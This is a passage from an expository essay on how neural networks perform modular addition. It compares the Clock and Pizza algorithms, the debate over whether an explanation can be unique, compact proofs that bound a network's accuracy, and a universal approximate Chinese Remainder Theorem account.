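Isolating circles also affected accuracy as expected. With one circle, the constant-attention network got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. With three circles, it got 91.4%. (Elsewhere, Zhong and colleagues report 99.7% for what seem to be the same three circles and don't explain the difference.) The learned-attention network's accuracy did not vary with a − b, and three circles were enough for 100%.

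The angle doubling is also visible in the weights of a simpler network, which had no attention and passed the sum of the two embeddings through two hidden layers. Zhong and colleagues traced its first circle through 44 neurons, multiplied out their weights, and found that for a point in direction t the combined output closely follows 8cos(2t + 2). Each group of neurons served a single circle. The second hidden layer's ReLU did almost nothing, since accuracy stayed at 100% without it. This evidence is directly about how the network computes, but the network's architecture suits the Pizza well.

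### Which networks use which algorithm

To see when each algorithm appears, Zhong and colleagues varied the *attention rate*, which sets the blend of constant and learned attention from 0 (constant) to 1 (fully learned). They kept only runs with perfect accuracy on the held-out pairs.

Among networks with circular embeddings, low attention rates mostly gave the Pizza and high rates mostly the Clock. Across widths from 32 to 512 (the number of values in an embedding), wider networks needed a higher attention rate before the Clock became the more common result, and the boundary between the two algorithms was almost a straight line. A proposed explanation is that the MLP layer gains more from extra width than attention does. The same pattern appeared with a smoother activation function than ReLU, with separate embeddings for the two inputs, and with an equals sign added as a third token.

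The architecture is therefore a good guide to the algorithm, but it does not determine it. Several tries at width 1,024 with fully learned attention produced a network with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995, which make it a Pizza by both measures. Another learned-attention network showed a Pizza-like pattern early in training and later lost it. Some networks fell in between, possibly because they ran the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. The classification is in dispute, since *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) recalculated both measures over every input and candidate and found that neither separates learned from constant attention.

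Most of the perfect networks are not on this map. Only 34.31% of one-layer runs, 9.95% of two-layer runs, 11.55% of three-layer runs and 6.08% of four-layer runs had circular embeddings. The other networks' embeddings formed lines or looping three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the study of the algorithms these networks use for later work.

The true share of networks with circles may be higher, because the test can miss them. A network counted as circular only if the four directions in which its embedding varies most matched single waves almost perfectly, with an average score of at least 99.5%. If two circles are about the same size, those directions can mix them, as happened in the 575-lab run whose four circles looked like a blob. Even if some "non-circular" networks do contain circles, nobody has shown that either formula fits them.

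### How far the logits can help

Someone who saved the logits during a full check could calculate distance irrelevance from them without looking at the weights. So the argument against the table of answers is weaker when applied to full checks in general.

Logits can also distinguish the Pizza algorithm from a similar one. A network could skip the doubling and score each candidate by how near the midpoint lies to that candidate's line through the centre. This gives the logit |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · |cos(w(a+b−c)/2)|, which also peaks at the right answer but falls off differently around it. Zhong and colleagues mention this version and report that trained networks don't commonly use it.

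But even a perfect fit to the logits would leave several circuits possible. Any network that averages circular embeddings and treats a and b alike will have the factor cos(w(a−b)/2) in its outputs, however it doubles the angle afterwards. Zhong and colleagues prove a simple version of this, so they define the Pizza by its output pattern instead of by a particular circuit. Which circuit the network uses matters to someone who wants to know what a given neuron does, but perhaps not to someone who only wants to know why the margins are uneven.

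Other systems can differ internally without differing in their outputs. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) constructs two small noisy networks, one with feedback between its units and one without, that have exactly the same input-output behaviour at a fixed delay, so no number of trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay can tell them apart. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 for the right network after about 17 trials, and recording four units gives the same odds after about four. For a wider family of these networks, however, even arbitrarily long internal recordings leave part of the structure undetermined.

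### Several explanations for one network

So far, looking inside a network has shown which algorithm it uses when its answers could not. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether this is true in general. They borrowed the term *identifiability* from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if the available data allow only one value for it. An explanation of a network would be identifiable if it were the only one to pass the field's tests.

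They trained networks on Boolean functions, rules such as "exactly one of the inputs is 1", and kept the networks small enough to list and test every candidate explanation. They did this in two ways. The first starts from the network, looks for a circuit (a part that reproduces the behaviour by itself), and interprets its neurons as logical operations. The second starts from an algorithm and looks for places in the network whose activity matches the algorithm's steps, including under interventions.

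Both approaches produced many explanations. In the main example, 85 circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and each had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, or about 45,500 explanations in all. Starting from algorithms gave 159 perfect matches. A search of a network trained on images of handwritten digits found 3,209 circuits.

This result is more troubling for the second view than the comparison of Clock and Pizza. Zhong and colleagues could find internal differences between their two networks, whereas Méloux and colleagues had full access to a single network and still found thousands of explanations that fit it. If modular addition networks are like this, checking every input does not determine which algorithm a network uses, and the usual internal tests may not either.

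It isn't clear how far this problem extends to modular addition networks. The circle formulas are much more constrained than an arbitrary assignment of logical operations to neurons, because a handful of frequencies has to reproduce 205,379 logits, and a 99% fit is hard to reach by accident. But nobody listed every possible algorithm for p = 59. The comparison covers only two candidates, and shows that the Pizza matches one network better than the Clock does. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, object in general to moving from a good fit to a single explanation, with the slogan "Validation is not identification." They examined ten interpretability papers and found none with a section on the assumptions under which its tests would single out one causal explanation.

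### Replies to the non-uniqueness result

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. If it only has to predict the network's behaviour and allow people to control it, several explanations can be acceptable at once. That standard is reasonable for much practical work, but it changes the second view, because the discovered algorithm would then be one of perhaps several useful descriptions of how the network adds.

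*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a later position paper from the same group, prefers this pragmatic standard but points out that someone who believes in one true algorithm also needs evidence that singles it out. It describes two sources of ambiguity. The first is too little evidence, as when only inputs and outputs are available, and the paper proposes restricting which explanations are allowed. The second is a network with several pathways that would each be enough on their own, so that removing one changes little. For this, the paper proposes more targeted interventions. Preferring the simplest explanation helps only up to a point, because two equally simple ones can remain.

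To test whether a network runs a proposed algorithm, researchers often replace part of its internal activity and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The test requires a map from the network's activity to the algorithm's steps, and the kinds of map allowed must be restricted. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under mild assumptions any network matches any algorithm. It also reports 100% on the test for language models with random weights. The problem does not arise in this form if the map may only rotate and scale the activity. The circle analyses meet that condition because each circle lies in a flat plane of the embedding, so this result doesn't undermine them.

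Some of the counted circuits may also be the same mechanism under different descriptions. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but those found with one kind of word also worked for the other. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the performance. To check their method, they trained small networks that used two different rules, and the method detected the difference. This is a good reply to the figure of 85 circuits, but it doesn't address the hundreds of interpretations per circuit, where the disagreement is about what the neurons compute.

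The number of alternatives also depends on the network. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* trained more small networks on Boolean functions and found that wider hidden layers produced significantly more equivalent circuits. Pushing a network to use fewer connections was only weakly related to uniqueness. The finding about width suggests that a modular addition network, with its 512 neurons, may have many equivalent circuits.

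*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested every subset of 12 selected neurons in trained language models on two-step questions. Overwriting all 12 could make a model give the intermediate answer, such as "Simba" for a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar". In 17 of the 28 cases where this worked, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model weakly preferred the right answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it strongly preferred it. Yavuz chose the dividing line between weak and strong preference after seeing some of the results, so the link to strength of preference needs a fresh test.

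In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks share an algorithm without having to name it. They make a family of variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour, then compare the internal activity of the two families. If the networks share an algorithm, a variant of one should be as similar to the other network as to its own original.

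They tried this on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate. The method distinguished all six. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, similarity averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The networks were built to contain known algorithms, so this was an easier test than trained networks would be. Still, it shows that internal activity can be used to distinguish algorithms that give nearly the same answers, and that the difference between two algorithms can be a matter of degree.

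## Third view: an explanation is worth what it saves over a full check

When several explanations fit one network, Gross and colleagues propose ranking them by how much work they save. Someone who understands how a network finds its answers should be able to guarantee its accuracy without running it on every input. A better understanding should let them guarantee higher accuracy for the same work, or the same accuracy for less.

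### Verifiers

A compact proof guarantees a lower bound on a network's performance, such as "this network gets at least 95% of inputs right", with less computation than a full check. The program that computes the bound is called a verifier. The verifiers in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2025) take as input the network's weights and an explanation in a form the program can use.

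A verifier must also be sound, meaning that the number it returns never exceeds the true accuracy, even if the explanation is false. Without this rule, the explanation requiring the least computation would be "the accuracy is 100%" for every network. A sound verifier can use the explanation to decide what to compute, but it must check any claim it relies on against the weights.

Two verifiers need no explanation. The empty proof requires no computation and always returns 0%, which is a valid lower bound on any network's accuracy. Researchers call such a bound vacuous. The full check returns the exact accuracy but requires the most computation. An explanation is worthwhile if it leads to a bound well above 0% with much less computation than the full check.

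No explanation covers everything in a network, so the verifier assumes that the unexplained parts take whatever values would do the most damage. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation.

### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues first tried this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head and no MLP layer, and their average accuracy is 99.92%. The head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into the output. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so 50 gets roughly 480 times as much as 45.

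The researchers turned this description into 102 proof strategies, which differ in how much of it they use. These are averages over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full check | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick described below | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

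The last column counts the numbers someone would still have to supply to describe the network's behaviour if the structure the proof assumes were correct. For the full check, these are all 64 logits for each of the 16.8 million inputs.

The cubic proof is named for its work, which grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, here 64. It checks sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Roughly speaking, the head's output is a weighted average, so a mixture of two smaller numbers can do no more harm than the worse of the two alone. The verifier can therefore certify the sequence 10, 50, 30, 20 by checking that the network gets all the simpler sequences right, such as 10, 50, 10, 20 and 30, 50, 30, 20.

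A sub-cubic proof can't check every combination of three numbers. Instead, it relies on the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. The 64 × 64 table of attention scores has one component about 620 times larger than the next, so the verifier can work with that component and bound the rest. It also groups all the numbers well below the maximum and assumes the worst case for them.

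The averaging trick shows how understanding can improve a bound without more computation. Suppose the verifier needs the lowest possible value of f(x, y) + g(y, z) but can only go through two variables at a time. Minimising f and g separately gives a valid bound, but it may be well below the true minimum because the two minima may use different values of y. If g depends mostly on y, the verifier can average g over z, add that average to f and minimise the sum, then minimise what is left of g separately. What is left varies little, so the bound is closer to the true minimum. The trick relies on knowing that g barely varies with z, and using that knowledge doubled the guarantee from 35% to 70%.

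Gross and colleagues also compared networks using the same kind of proof. A network's bound tended to be higher the more completely the largest component dominated its attention table. In the clearest case, this dominance accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds. The explanation was the same for all the networks, so the bounds reflected how well it fitted each one.

### Why small errors ruin cheap bounds

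The attention table is a product of several matrices. Approximating each matrix separately would take even less computation, and each approximation is good. But without information about how the errors combine, a verifier has to allow for the case where they reinforce each other. Gross and colleagues found that the resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was trivial.

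Suppose 512 neurons contribute to a logit, and an explanation predicts each contribution to within 0.01. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the total error is around 0.2. In the worst case, they add up to 5.12. A network whose correct answer leads by 1 would be safe in practice, but the verifier couldn't certify it. Ruling out the worst case requires either finding a reason why the errors cancel or multiplying everything out, which the proof was supposed to avoid. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short reason exists.

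Depth makes this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to build compact proofs for larger models without writing each one by hand. Its main experiments use a small language model that writes stories. The explanation comes from a crosscoder, a second trained network that describes the model's activity at many layers as a combination of shared features. The proof goes through the model layer by layer. Each layer can multiply the existing error by at most K, the most it can stretch the difference between any two inputs, and the crosscoder's description of that layer adds new error. If K is 10 at every layer, an error of 0.01 could grow to 100 after four layers.

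Part of the added error arises because the proof treats each neuron as if a single feature drove it. In ordinary crosscoders, the largest feature supplies only 30% of the total on average. Adding a penalty during training raised this share to 60%, and the crosscoder still reproduced the model's activity almost as well. Even so, the bounds were useful only within a single MLP layer and were vacuous for the whole model.

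### Two accounts of the same networks

The test closest to modular addition comes from Wu and colleagues. Yip and colleagues had already applied the approach to the MLP layer of modular addition networks. The networks Wu and colleagues studied compose permutations, or reorderings, of five objects: applying two in succession gives another permutation. There are 120 permutations, so the task has 14,400 input pairs, slightly more than addition modulo 113. The order of the inputs matters, unlike in addition. The networks have one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and no attention.

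Two groups had already explained such networks in different ways. Chughtai and colleagues proposed what is in effect a many-dimensional Clock. Each permutation corresponds to a matrix that rotates or reflects a space, and multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. On their account, the network multiplies the matrices for its two inputs and compares the product with the matrix for each candidate answer. They didn't say how the ReLU neurons carry out the multiplication.

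Stander and colleagues interpreted the network's computation as a process of elimination. They noticed that a neuron's input weights are nearly constant within certain sets of permutations called cosets. A typical neuron is inactive if the combined permutation sends a particular object to a particular place, and may be active otherwise. When active, it favours candidate answers that don't send that object there. This account doesn't specify much about the weights, including whether they are large enough in the right places for the elimination to work.

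Wu and colleagues found both patterns in all the networks they examined. Their own account combines them in one picture. Imagine the five objects as the corners of a regular shape in four dimensions. (With four objects, the shape is an ordinary tetrahedron.) Each permutation then rotates or reflects the shape so that corners land on corners. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The network uses one fixed direction in the space, so that every corner has a height along it.
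2. For each pair of corners i and j, a neuron compares the height of i after undoing the permutation x with the height of j after applying the permutation y. It outputs the difference if that is positive, and zero otherwise.
3. If the combined permutation takes j to i, both moves lead to the same corner. The heights are equal and the neuron is silent.
4. If the neuron is active, its output weights lower the scores of all candidates that take j to i, relative to the other candidates.

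The right answer incurs none of these penalties, because the neurons that would lower its score are inactive. A wrong candidate misplaces at least one corner. If the heights all differ, some corner is then higher than it should be, so at least one active neuron lowers the candidate's score. If the heights are one unit apart, the nearest wrong candidates swap two neighbouring heights and score 1 less than the right answer. A candidate that reverses all five heights scores 6 less.

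These gaps are the same for all 14,400 input pairs, because a candidate's penalty depends only on how it differs from the right answer. The Clock has this property too, but the Pizza doesn't. When a network has this property, a verifier can run an idealised version of it once and apply the resulting margin to every pair.

### What the bounds revealed in 100 networks

The verifier first builds an idealised network that follows the account exactly, using the corners and directions found in the real one. It computes the idealised margin with a single run. It then uses the weights to bound how far the real and idealised logits could differ, and counts the pairs whose margin exceeds that bound. The real network must be right on those pairs. The work grows with the square of the number of permutations, compared with the cube for a full check.

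Over 100 networks, the full check took 2.20 seconds on average and the verifier took 0.75 seconds. The full check found an average accuracy of 100%, while the verifier's lower bound on accuracy averaged 50.4%. The verifier's average is misleading because most networks had a bound near either 100% or zero. The bound was at least 95% for 45% of all the networks.

A verifier based on the coset account returned 0% for every network. Its idealised networks had a positive margin, but their logits could differ from the real ones by more than that margin. Stander and colleagues hadn't mentioned the bias, a constant that the network adds to each logit. To test the account more fairly, Wu and colleagues also trained networks without a bias, but the bounds were still vacuous.

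Wu and colleagues examined the networks for which their account had failed. In some, the direction varied across neurons, and in others, some pairs of corners had no neuron. The networks with varying directions also had higher losses and larger weights, as if training had reached a poorer solution. Of the 100 networks, 45 departed from the account in at least one of these ways.

The other 55 had an average bound of 91.7%, which alone accounts for the overall average of 50.4%, so the 45 exceptions must have had bounds of almost zero. The division is this clean partly because the verifier checks that the direction is constant. Still, Wu and colleagues report that they found the gaps in their understanding by trying and failing to prove good bounds. A full check could not have revealed those gaps, because almost all the networks were perfectly accurate.

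### Bounds and interventions as evidence

Stander and colleagues had supported the coset account with interventions on the network. Wu and colleagues repeated these on networks that add modulo 53. The coset account cannot be true of such networks. Because 53 is prime, its numbers don't divide into equal families, except for the useless cases of 53 families of one or one family of 53. The accuracies below are averages over 128 networks for each task:

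| Intervention | Permutations | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the embeddings of the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

Each change had the same kind of effect on both tasks, so the original results weakly supported the coset account. Wu and colleagues can explain some of those results without it. In their account, for instance, the absolute value does no harm because only the part of a neuron's response that is the same for x and −x affects the answer. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* gave the same explanation for its p = 23 network, and any other account in which only that part affects the answer would make the same prediction.

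The same caution applies to the ablations of the p = 113 network. They are good evidence that the network relies on its five circles, but they are not evidence that it uses the Clock rather than the Pizza, because a Pizza network would also fail without its circles.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the two methods have opposite strengths. An intervention that doesn't have the predicted effect is strong evidence against an explanation, but a successful prediction is weaker evidence for it. A tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, while a vacuous bound is only weak evidence against it, because someone has to translate the informal explanation into a verifier and may make the verifier more pessimistic than necessary. The coset verifier could be an example. But a tight bound is strong evidence only if computing it also takes less computation than a full check, which gives the tightest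 possible bound with no explanation.

### Competing with random sampling

Gross and colleagues suggest that estimates for the typical case might avoid the problem of compounding errors. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, has been developing such estimates. It compares them with random sampling, the usual way to estimate a network's average output when there are too many inputs to try.

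ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets out a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. It holds that every network has an explanation, no larger than roughly the network itself, that lets an estimator do at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computation. The estimator must be mechanistic, meaning it reasons from the network's structure and doesn't generalise from examples. ARC has not yet formally defined "mechanistic". ARC illustrates the possible savings with an alarm that sounds only if three independent conditions hold, each with a chance of one in a million. Someone who knows this can estimate each chance separately and multiply them, which takes about three million samples. Without that knowledge, estimating the combined chance of 10⁻¹⁸ would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

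As with compact proofs, someone could cheat by supplying the answer as the explanation. Soundness prevents this in a verifier, but ARC doesn't require its estimators to check whether an explanation is true. Instead, ARC fixes part of the input at random and asks for the average output over the rest. The explanation has to help with many such questions, so writing down one answer in advance is no use.

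The clearest success so far is with untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from May 2026, describes a method that follows averages, variances and more complicated statistics from layer to layer without running the network. For random networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the error of sampling with less than a hundredth of the operations. However, the method relies on the weights being random, and it leaves out statistics that training can make important. The accompanying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), conjectures that mechanistic methods can match any estimation procedure if they have access to the training history. If so, it would be possible to estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play.

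Trained networks are much harder, even tiny ones like those in ARC's *AlgZoo*, several of which find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For one with 10 weights, a handful of operations was enough to predict its error rate of about 1 in 13,000. For another with 432 weights, ARC worked out what five of the 16 neurons compute but could not produce an estimate that competed with sampling.

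*AlgZoo* also proposes a stricter measure, surprise accounting, which counts in bits how much coincidence an explanation leaves or relies on. An explanation gives full understanding if the total is no greater than the amount of selection that training applied to the network. By this measure, a full check of the p = 113 network explains very little, because it records 12,769 correct answers and leaves each one as a coincidence with a chance of 1 in 113. That is 6.8 bits per answer, or about 87,000 bits in all. The Clock accounts for all the answers together, but it relies on many weights fitting waves, and those coincidences count too, so it isn't obvious how much better it would do. ARC gives no figure for modular addition.

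### Does a low cost measure understanding?

Some researchers judge an explanation partly by how much computation it requires. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) assesses interpretability methods by the virtues philosophers look for in explanations, and treats compact proofs as a direct test of accuracy and simplicity. A summary of the talk *Low probability estimation* suggests that the matching sampling principle could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

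But in the results of Gross and colleagues, the savings correspond only loosely to understanding. The cubic proof uses only a little of their description of the networks, yet it reduces the work by a factor of about four million. The sub-cubic proofs need the whole description to avoid vacuous bounds, but they reduce the work by only a further factor of 16, and the guarantee falls by 25 percentage points. If savings measured understanding, nearly all of it would come from the fact that attention takes weighted averages, which is true of every network with this architecture.

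A bound also doesn't reflect partial explanations. The coset account scored 0%, the same as the empty proof, although the pattern it describes was present in all the networks. Some of what we learn from an explanation also has no effect on the bound. Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learn one four-dimensional set of matrices much more often than another, for no apparent reason. In the account of Wu and colleagues, the smallest shape for the common set has 5 corners and the smallest for the rare set has 10. The network needs a neuron for every pair of corners, so these shapes need 25 and 100 neurons. This is a good explanation of what training tends to produce, but it doesn't make the verifier any faster.

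In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) propose scoring an explanation by its faithfulness to the network and the complexity of its description. This might be fairer to partial explanations, since nobody would have to turn them into verifiers first, but it would give up the guarantee a verifier provides.

ARC cares more about what an explanation can be used for than whether people can understand it. It expects explanations of large networks to be as incomprehensible to people as the networks themselves, and wants an algorithm to read them. Such explanations could, for instance, help estimate the chance of a rare and dangerous output without helping people understand how the network works. They may also be too hard to find. In *returning to arc*, written in 2026, ARC's executive director considers it very likely that good explanations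 of neural networks exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is not much harder than training the networks.

Modular addition networks are so small that the time saved has almost no practical value. Wu and colleagues saved about a second and a half per network, and finding the explanation must have taken far longer. Their proof also gives only a lower bound on accuracy, while the full check gives the exact figure. The useful result was the list of networks for which the proof failed, because those were the ones they had not yet understood.

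## Fourth view: an explanation is worth the range of networks it covers

A full check and a compact proof each apply to only one set of weights, so anyone who retrains the network has to run the check or the proof's verifier again. On the fourth view, the best explanation carries over to networks nobody has examined yet, with other moduli, random seeds, depths and architectures. The most ambitious candidate comes from Gavin McCracken and colleagues, who argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock, the Pizza and other proposed mechanisms are all versions of one scheme, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

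### From cosets to approximate cosets

The ordinary Chinese Remainder Theorem applies when the modulus is a product of numbers with no common factor, such as 15 = 3 × 5. To add 9 and 11 modulo 15, one can work modulo 3 and modulo 5 separately. The sum leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, so the answer is 2, 5, 8, 11 or 14. It leaves remainder 0 when divided by 5, so the answer is 0, 5 or 10. Only 5 is on both lists. Each list is a coset, here a set of numbers with the same remainder.

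Placing numbers around a circle can group them into cosets. With modulus 15 and frequency 5, each number sits 120 degrees from the next, so there are only three positions, one for each remainder modulo 3. With frequency 3 there are five positions, one for each remainder modulo 5. A network with both circles therefore has the two remainders the theorem requires.

McCracken and colleagues expected networks to do this whenever the modulus had suitable factors. Instead, networks often learned one frequency that matched a factor and several that didn't, and the neurons for both kinds looked alike. With a prime modulus, no frequency matches. The researchers therefore loosened the definition. An approximate coset is a run of neighbouring positions on a circle, whether or not the numbers share a remainder. For p = 59, these are the numbers within two positions of 6, the answer to 20 + 45:

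| Frequency | Difference between neighbours | Numbers within two positions of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 7 | 51, 58, 6, 13, 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 25, 45, 6, 26, 46 |
| 44 | 4 | 57, 2, 6, 10, 14 |

Only 6 appears in every row. But the cut-off at two positions is arbitrary, and a network has no such lists. In the Clock formula, each circle gives a positive score to the 29 of 59 candidates that are less than a quarter turn from the answer. Nine candidates score positively on all three circles, so the network has to add up the scores to single out 6.

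In the general scheme, a network uses a small number of frequencies, roughly the logarithm of the modulus. Each frequency has a group of wave-shaped neurons that respond to different approximate cosets containing the answer. McCracken and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, a standard graph-exploration method that programmers can implement with different data structures. The Clock and the Pizza would be two implementations of the same scheme.

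To test the scheme, they fitted waves to the neurons of trained networks, replaced the neurons with those waves and measured accuracy again. They did this for transformers and networks without attention, with one to four layers, across a wide grid of learning rates and weight-decay strengths, with ten seeds per setting. Accuracy stayed perfect over much of the grid. In transformers, the layers after the first also needed waves in a + b. About a quarter of the runs for modulus 91 contained some neurons that mixed several frequencies, but removing such neurons from one network hardly changed its accuracy.

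The scheme may also cover networks that Zhong and colleagues had set aside because their embeddings formed looping curves instead of circles. In one network for modulus 91, McCracken and colleagues plotted pairs of the directions in which the embedding varied most. Two directions with the same frequency gave a circle, and two with different frequencies gave a looping curve. If other networks are like this one, plotting directions with the same frequency together would turn many of the looping curves into circles.

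### How many frequencies a network needs

The scheme comes with a theorem about the number of frequencies. It assumes that the logit of each candidate is a sum of m waves of equal strength with randomly chosen frequencies, so the correct answer scores m. Let n be the modulus, δ the required margin per frequency and ρ the required probability of success. If

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

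then, with probability at least ρ, every wrong answer is more than δm behind.

With ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the second term in the numerator is zero and the denominator is 2.447. For a modulus of 59, the right-hand side is 2 × 4.078 / 2.447 = 3.33, so four frequencies are enough. For a modulus of 5,900, it is 7.10, so eight are enough. The number of frequencies doubles while the number of pairs to check grows ten-thousandfold, from 3,481 to about 34.8 million. Requiring a 99% chance of success raises the number of frequencies to seven for the smaller modulus and eleven for the larger.

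The growth is slow because a wrong candidate can cause an error only if it is close to the right answer on every circle. Each extra circle makes this rarer by a roughly constant factor, while the number of wrong candidates grows only in proportion to the modulus.

The theorem's proof is not fully rigorous. It replaces each cosine with a parabola that is accurate only near the peak, and McCracken and colleagues call the argument a heuristic. The proof's last simplification makes the result conservative in this case. For p = 59, the expression before that step puts the chance that three frequencies reach the margin at about three in four.

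The researchers counted frequencies in three kinds of trained network, and the predicted logarithmic curve fitted all three closely. They tested networks without attention for moduli from 3 to 4,999, and transformers with constant or learned attention for moduli up to 4,013. The moduli included primes, powers of two and numbers with many factors.

This supports the shape of the curve more than its height. The height depends on δ and ρ, and the researchers say it is unclear which values suit a real network. They also changed the training settings along with the modulus. In the networks without attention, weight decay was ten thousand times weaker for the largest modulus than for the smallest, and the number of neurons grew in proportion to the modulus. They found that wider networks tend to learn fewer frequencies, so the modulus was not the only influence on the number of frequencies.

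*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* gives some independent evidence that extra frequencies help. In idealised networks built for p = 23, with 128 neurons each, the average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four and about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all eleven.

The one large exception is a network with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which learns every available frequency (29 for p = 59). Adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful. McCracken and colleagues found this change and say they can't explain it. The theorem gives a number of frequencies that is sufficient, so networks can learn more without contradicting it.

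### Why training finds waves

An account that covers many networks should also explain why they turn out alike. The first attempts started from the solution. In 2023 Andrey Gromov worked out by hand the weights of a one-hidden-layer network that does modular addition with neurons that square their inputs. Each neuron carries a single wave, and the network uses every frequency. Depen Morwani and colleagues then proved that this kind of solution has the largest possible margin for weights of a given size, with size measured in an unusual way. The proof fits the exception above, where networks do learn every frequency, but it doesn't show that training reaches this solution.

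*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* relates the margin to the training loss. While the weights are tiny, the network gives all answers nearly the same probability. The loss is then approximately a constant minus the average gap between the correct logit and the mean logit, so lowering the loss widens that gap.

The same work follows each frequency inside a single neuron. Let α be the strength of the wave in the input weights and β its strength in the output weights. Let D be the misalignment, the angle between the output wave's phase and twice the input wave's phase. Early in training, their rates of change are approximately

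α′ = 2p · αβ · cos D

β′ = p · α² · cos D

D′ = −p · (4β − α²/β) · sin D

A well-aligned wave grows faster, and a stronger wave generally aligns faster. The frequencies don't affect each other at this stage, so small initial differences decide which one dominates. Suppose two waves in a neuron are both aligned, with α equal to √2 times β, a ratio the equations preserve. Then β′ = 2pβ². If one wave starts 10% stronger, by the time it has grown a hundredfold the other has grown only tenfold, and the stronger wave is now eleven times the size of the weaker. (A hundredfold growth may take the weights out of the range where the approximation holds, but the direction is clear.)

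The proofs cover two-layer networks with squaring neurons that start with very small weights and train on all the input pairs. In the main theorems, each neuron starts with a single frequency. Another result covers competition between frequencies that start at equal strength. For ReLU neurons, the researchers prove only how one update spreads a wave to other frequencies. The effect at r times the original frequency is about 1/r² of the effect at the original frequency, so the neuron stays close to a single wave. The full account of ReLU networks, including the stages of grokking, is based on observation.

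They also prove what the trained network computes if it uses every frequency equally and its phases are evenly spread. Its logits peak at the right answer, with two false peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. For 20 + 45 with p = 59, the false peaks are at 40 and 31. On the fourth view, this result is valuable because it identifies the wrong answers with the highest logits for every pair and every odd prime modulus before anyone trains the network. The result doesn't apply to networks that use only a few frequencies.

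These derivations describe the weights in terms of waves from the outset. *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, as the first view explained, derives the waves from the training data instead. But its proof keeps only the leading terms of the gradient and needs an activation function that is smooth at zero, which ReLU is not. The main experiments used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and weight decay shrank most neurons to almost nothing. The proposed explanation is that a neuron survives only if one of its waves starts growing rapidly before weight decay has shrunk the neuron too far.

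### Beyond addition

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to every finite group. A group, such as the permutations in the third view, is a set with a reversible way of combining its members. Each group has irreducible representations, which are the basic ways of translating its members into matrices. For addition modulo p, these correspond to the circles, one for each frequency.

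He and colleagues prove that from almost every random start, each neuron ends up using one irreducible representation, together with its mirror image where the two differ. The network again has two layers and squaring neurons, and it trains on the full table. The proof differs from ordinary training in two important ways. It uses a simplified loss that is guaranteed to track the real one only for a limited time, although the conclusion is about where training ends. It also splits training into two stages, first setting the directions of the weights and then their scale. They prove that the trained network is perfectly accurate for groups in which the order of the inputs doesn't matter, but only observe this for other groups.

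Knowing which features are possible isn't enough to predict which ones a network will learn. In experiments on the 24 permutations of four objects, neurons learned the larger representations more often, even though the quantity that training increases can reach higher values for small ones. He and colleagues attribute this to the random initialization, which puts more of the weight on large representations.

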